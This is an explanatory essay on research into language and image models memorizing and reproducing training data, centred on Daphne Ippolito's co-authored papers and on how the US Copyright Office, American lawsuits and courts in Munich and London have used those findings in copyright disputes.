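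To find out how much overlap is normal in human prose, the researchers ran the same test on Reddit stories, Reddit explanations and 4,388 film reviews. The median overlap was zero for all three, but the mean for film reviews was over 7%, about the same as Gemini's overall average. When the researchers checked the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, they found that 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from other sites.

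Another comparison helps separate memorization from coincidence. The models wrote news articles about events from before and after their training ended, and the overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. This suggests roughly half of the overlap in the articles about earlier events came from sources other than coverage of the event, such as stock phrases or older stories.

Telling a model not to copy lowered the average, from around 16% to around 6% for Llama 3.1, but models still occasionally produced matches of 600 to 700 characters. The results from Aerni and colleagues therefore give some support to both sides. Long copies do reach people who never asked for them, but far less often than one might expect from extraction totals.

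### Which copy the model learned from

If a model outputs a paragraph from a novel, the match alone doesn't show whether the developer trained it on the novel itself or on a review or fan's website that quoted the paragraph.

Carlini and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in 2022 when they checked the model's continuations for passages that occurred 100 times in the Pile. Only 15.8% of the continuations matched the one in the passage they had sampled, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the Pile.

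Cooper and colleagues found a clearer example in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Microsoft's Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced text from four short passages of the book. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources. A careless researcher would have taken them as evidence that Microsoft had trained the model on Coates's book.

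Quotations can't explain why nearly all of *1984* can be extracted from a model. In a case like that, the model must have learned from the full text in some form, but the developer could have obtained that text from any of several editions or uploads.

Finding the web page wouldn't necessarily identify the owner either. Ippolito, Katherine Lee and A. Feder Cooper explain why in "The Devil is in the Training Data", their chapter in the July 2023 explainer by Lee and colleagues. A dataset's creators may know which website a paragraph came from without knowing who wrote it or whether the site had permission to post it. One person can publish a chat log without the other's consent. A Twitter user once posted all of *The Fast and the Furious* in two-minute clips, and people repost code on GitHub without its license. They also distinguish material in the public domain, which anyone may copy, from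 material that is merely publicly available. Fan fiction on an open website is free to read, but its writers keep their copyright.

Ippolito and her co-authors present all this as a result of choices. Dataset creators choose sources and then automatic filters, and they usually can't test each decision because training a large model can cost millions of dollars. Older datasets were small enough for people to track where each item came from. The creators of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, knew that the digits came from high school students and Census Bureau employees. Ippolito and her co-authors argue that developers gave up such records when they chose to scrape the web, and could have chosen differently. They leave the question of whether such training is lawful to a later part of the series.

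Credits and license notices often repeat across many documents. Lee and colleagues warned in 2021 that deduplicating training data might therefore delete only the attribution, so that a model learns the text without it.

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data. In the abstract of her 2024 talk for the Stanford NLP Group, Ippolito complained that developers often release little more than the proportions of news, code and other sources. She added that extraction offers a way around this secrecy, but it is only a partial one. Extraction is more likely to recover text that occurred many times in the data, and it won't reveal a book that the developer used but the model didn't memorize.

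## How courts and policymakers have used the findings

The US Copyright Office and lawyers on both sides of several lawsuits have used papers that Ippolito co-wrote. The papers are good evidence that models can reproduce training data, but their percentages are less reliable when applied to a different model or to a particular plaintiff's work.

### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites at least five papers that Ippolito co-wrote. The Office, which advises Congress, wrote this report on AI training after requesting public comments and receiving more than 10,000.

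Two of the five papers concern training data. The Office cites the 2021 deduplication paper when it says that removing repeated text may reduce memorization. It cites *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre, Ippolito and others, when it says that public-domain works may be old, so models trained on them can do worse with modern language. If anything, the second point helps developers who say free material alone isn't enough.

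The Office also cites a comment from "GenLaw Participants" warning that "publicly available" doesn't mean "authorized". GenLaw was a 2023 workshop on generative AI and law. Ippolito took part, and she and her co-authors drew the same distinction in their chapter for lawyers. But the citation names no individuals, and her attendance doesn't show that she signed the comment, so it shouldn't be attributed to her.

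Commenters disagreed about whether models hold copies of their training data. Google, where Ippolito also works, told the Office that they don't. OpenAI conceded that models memorize text on rare occasions but called this "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited the memorization rate of about 1% from the 2022 study by Carlini, Lee and colleagues, which Ippolito co-wrote. The Office interpreted the same figure differently, saying that even 1% may not be trivial because the model's training data, the Pile, holds more than 200 million documents. Under either interpretation, the figure is of limited use to a copyright owner, because it was a minimum for one model and counted short passages of every kind, including text that nobody would sue over.

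The Office drew on Cooper and Grimmelmann to explain how a list of numbers could hold a text. They point out that the patterns a model learns can range from very abstract to very specific. One of the Office's examples is the linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence nobody would write by accident. When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the word "Colorless", the next word, "green", had a probability of 20%, and each word after that had a probability above 90%. Multiplying these gives at least a 14% chance of getting the whole sentence from a one-word prompt.

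The Office then turned to the 2023 image study, another of Ippolito's joint papers. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, Stable Diffusion had produced a nearly identical copy of a portrait in its training data. The Office's argument runs roughly like this:

1. The prompt contained only a name, so the expression in the picture must have come from the model's weights.
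2. The weights don't change once training ends, so the picture is "fixed" in them, as the law requires of a copy.
3. Software can display the picture, so people can perceive it with a machine's help.
4. There is therefore a "strong argument" that anyone who copies the weights reproduces the picture.

The Office compared the weights to a JPEG file, which also stores an image as numbers. Its argument applies to people who download a model but had no part in training it. According to figures the Office took from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in a month.

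The image study can support this argument because one clear copy is enough, however rare such copies are. But the argument covers only the works that a model has memorized. The Office wrote that copying the weights infringes only where they retain substantial protected expression from the work in question, and a defendant can still plead fair use. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, objected that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes while its training images take up around 80,000 gigabytes. Weights of that size cannot store every training image, but they could easily store a hundred portraits.

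On output filters, the Office came to the same view as Ippolito's verbatim-filter paper, that they are fallible, but it cited other researchers.

The Office's analysis doesn't bind any court, and its status is unusually uncertain. As IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) recounts, the Office released the report a day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and a day before it reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. The report was a "pre-publication" version, and no final version had appeared by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025).

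### Lawsuits in the United States

The research was received least favorably in a lawsuit over GitHub's Copilot. The programmers who sued cited the 2022 study by Carlini, Lee and colleagues to argue that Copilot was increasingly likely to output their code verbatim. The judge found this unpersuasive, in a ruling that Carlini quotes at length. The study wasn't only about Copilot and didn't test the plaintiffs' code. The plaintiffs had tried and failed to make Copilot produce an identical copy of their code, and had conceded that it more often produced a modified version.

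Carlini thinks the judge got this right. His team had measured models without the extra training that turns a raw model into a product, and Copilot might behave differently. Ippolito's verbatim-filter paper did test Copilot, and found restyled copies of well-known code. But it might not have helped these plaintiffs either, because they needed identical copies, and evidence that a model tends to alter what it copies would support the defense.

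Ippolito's joint work fared better in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which a group of artists sued the maker of Stable Diffusion and several other companies. In 2023 the judge dismissed their claim that the model was itself an infringing work. The artists tried again and cited the image study among other things. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that had used Stable Diffusion, replied that the study weakened their case, because the researchers had tried 350,000 of the most duplicated images and recovered only 109. DeviantArt argued that this made it doubtful that the model could reproduce a particular plaintiff's work.

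In August 2024 the judge let the new claims go ahead. He wrote that the study was only one part of the artists' allegations, and that it would be wrong to rely on the defendants' account of its sample and methods, which the artists disputed. At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible, so the order doesn't establish that Stable Diffusion contains anyone's art. DeviantArt's question is a good one, but the image study can't resolve it because the researchers chose images by how often they were duplicated, rather than by who made them. Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026 that American courts had not yet addressed whether a model is a copy.

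Carlini describes other documents that draw conclusions the image study doesn't support. One compares the 109 copies with the 175 million images the researchers generated. Carlini says the right comparison is with the 350,000 training images they tried to recover, and that even this could mislead, because a team looking for copyrighted art might have searched differently and found much more. On the other side, Getty Images accurately cited the study as evidence that Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces training images, but none of the copies the researchers found came from Getty.

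Another filing quoted a line from the study saying that developers explicitly train diffusion models to reconstruct the training set. Carlini explains that the line describes the mathematics of training, not what anyone wants the model to do. He takes this distinction from *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, by Cooper, Lee and colleagues, including Ippolito. In machine learning, an "objective" is a function that the software optimizes during training, while a "goal" is what the developers hope to achieve.

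Judges have been more interested in whether a model outputs the plaintiff's own work. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023), the judge called it "nonsensical" to claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing adaptations of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Llama produced copies of their books, and the Copyright Office thought this explained why their claim failed while the one in *Andersen* survived. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the judge dismissed a claim that every output of a model infringes the books it was trained on.

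The New York Times avoided this problem in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI by alleging that the models' outputs were substantially similar to its articles. Lemley and Cooper report that in 2025 the court refused to dismiss that claim. It is the same kind of claim that Ippolito's papers make, but it is about the Times's own articles, which makes it more useful to the newspaper than any average rate. The case continues, and according to Sag, fair use was still undecided in late October 2026.

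Music publishers suing Anthropic said they had found 500 examples of the company's model producing nearly identical lyrics when simply asked for them. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that by January 2025 Anthropic had agreed to a court order that requires it to keep its safeguards against infringing outputs and provides for disputes over how well they work. Ippolito's verbatim-filter paper is directly relevant to such disputes because a filter can score almost perfectly on a test for exact copies and still let altered lyrics through.

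According to the legal news notice *Authors* (Mealey's, 2026), writers in a proposed class action in San Francisco opposed an attempt in August 2026 to exclude their expert's evidence. They argued that he easily meets the standard for admissibility. The expert had relied on a language model for his tests and concluded that the defendant's model memorizes authors' styles and works. His claim about styles is odd because copyright doesn't generally protect style, and the workshop report by Cooper and colleagues lists "memorizing" an artist's style among the ways people outside machine learning misunderstand the term.

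### Munich and London

Two European courts have gone further than any American court on whether a model itself can be an infringing copy, and they reached opposite results. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society. According to Lemley and Cooper, the court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs, and that the outputs also infringed. The High Court in London held the same year, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's images.

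According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the London court on expert witnesses. Getty's side had gotten Stable Diffusion to output the company's trademark by imitating the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. The London court acknowledged that this dependence on outside knowledge was a limitation.

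The two rulings may conflict less than they seem. ChatGPT output the lyrics themselves, whereas a Getty trademark on a generated picture suggests only that the training data contained many pictures with that mark. The Munich court accepted the kind of claim Ippolito's papers make, but these accounts don't connect either ruling to her work specifically. Both decisions come from courts of first instance, so higher courts may disagree.

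### Whether a model can be a copy

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times's lawsuit by suggesting that toothpick makers violate its copyright too, because the digits of a toothpick's length, measured at exactly the right point, will encode any article. On this view a model is a neutral tool, and whoever writes the prompt is responsible for the output.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model contains any training data it has memorized, so they reject the idea that it is a neutral tool. They count a work as memorized if someone can reconstruct it by any means, including methods that no ordinary user would try. The toothpick joke works because the instructions for where to measure would have to contain the entire article, but the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" contains almost none of the portrait, so the portrait must come from the model.

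Adi Haviv of Tel Aviv University and four colleagues take the other side in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. They accept that models encode information about their training data but deny that extraction proves a model holds a copy in the legal sense. A PDF counts as a copy because standard software can open it, but an encrypted PDF arguably doesn't if nobody has the key, even though it holds the same information. They think extraction is more like recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes effort and prior knowledge. For instance, the researchers who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model prompted it with text from the book.

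Haviv and colleagues also compare extraction to reconstructing what a person saw from a brain scan, which doesn't mean that the brain contains a copy of the picture. They stress the role of the user too. In 2004 an American court held that merely owning a machine that others use to make illegal copies isn't enough for direct liability. They therefore want researchers to assess the risk that particular outputs infringe, instead of using memorization as a proxy for infringement.

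The *Gatsby* objection is weaker than it sounds. A prompt from the book helps the model locate the passage, but it doesn't contain the 50 tokens that come next. Llama 3.1 70B also produced nearly all of *Harry Potter* from only a few words of its first line. The objection is stronger on the question of harm, because someone who already has enough of a book to prompt for every passage has little reason to extract it.

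Some legal scholars would reach a similar result without the technical argument. Oren Bracha, whom Haviv and colleagues cite, argues that copyright protects expression and that the physical side of copying falls outside it. On his view, showing that a model's weights contain a text would be irrelevant.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content* (2025), a post on a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, argues that a plaintiff should have to produce an actual output of the work as proof. It cites a 1969 case in which a court refused to let a plaintiff use statistical probability to prove who had sold a tire, because the answer would be a guess. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because anyone with a model's weights can rerun a prompt, while nobody can rerun the sale of a tire. A passage with a 60% chance of appearing will soon turn up, but one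 with a one-in-a-thousand chance may take thousands of attempts, and a jury might reasonably wonder what that result proves.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in an early version of the study that extracted *Harry Potter*, complained that plaintiffs and defendants both oversimplify the relationship between memorization and copyright. Lemley and Cooper's forecast takes something from each side. They accept that weights can encode a work, but expect courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. (Cooper also co-wrote the essay with Grimmelmann. The two pieces are compatible, since one is mainly about what a model contains and the other about what judges will probably do.)

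On that test, *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as a copy, and *Sandman Slim* probably wouldn't. Books in between are harder to classify. *Beloved* looks much easier to extract with a long prompt than with a short one, and it isn't clear which prompt a court should use. A developer can also make extraction harder by putting a filter around the model without changing the weights, so whether the weights are a copy might depend on software that isn't part of them.

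### Where Ippolito's statements fit

Ippolito comes closest to this argument in the report of the GenLaw workshop, which took place in Honolulu in July 2023. She is one of four authors credited with equal contributions. Cooper and colleagues write there that a model has memorized something when it "encodes details from its training data" and can therefore generate outputs that closely resemble that data. They mention that some people use "memorized" to mean the model contains a perfect copy, but they don't say whether the law would treat that as a copy.

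This matches Cooper and Grimmelmann's account of the technology but doesn't address their legal conclusion. Nothing more should be inferred from Ippolito's name on the report. The author list also includes Cooper, Grimmelmann, Lemley, Carlini and employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, and according to a note in the report, the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

Her experiments are relevant to Lemley and Cooper's test because they show how much the length and style of a prompt affect what a model outputs. She and her co-authors don't say how easy extraction must be to matter legally.

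Ippolito's views overlap with those of Haviv and colleagues more than one might expect. The workshop report emphasizes that models don't memorize deliberately, and that developers don't treat the examples that end up memorized any differently during training. The verbatim-filter paper also questions whether one definition of memorization could suit every kind of text. But the same paper gives copyright as one reason to study memorization, and Ippolito hasn't argued that researchers should keep the two apart.

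For the same reason, Carlini's warning to lawyers only partly applies to her. He writes that his papers are about privacy, that most of the text his team extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate, and that lawyers would do better to collect their own evidence. He also writes that to deny that models memorize "is to deny science". His points about samples and worst-case prompts apply to the papers he wrote with Ippolito, but his account of his motives covers only himself. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a law article by Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, lists her filter paper among its references.

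Ippolito does not appear to have published anything on who should be liable when a user deliberately extracts a copyrighted work, although Haviv and colleagues' argument depends partly on that question.
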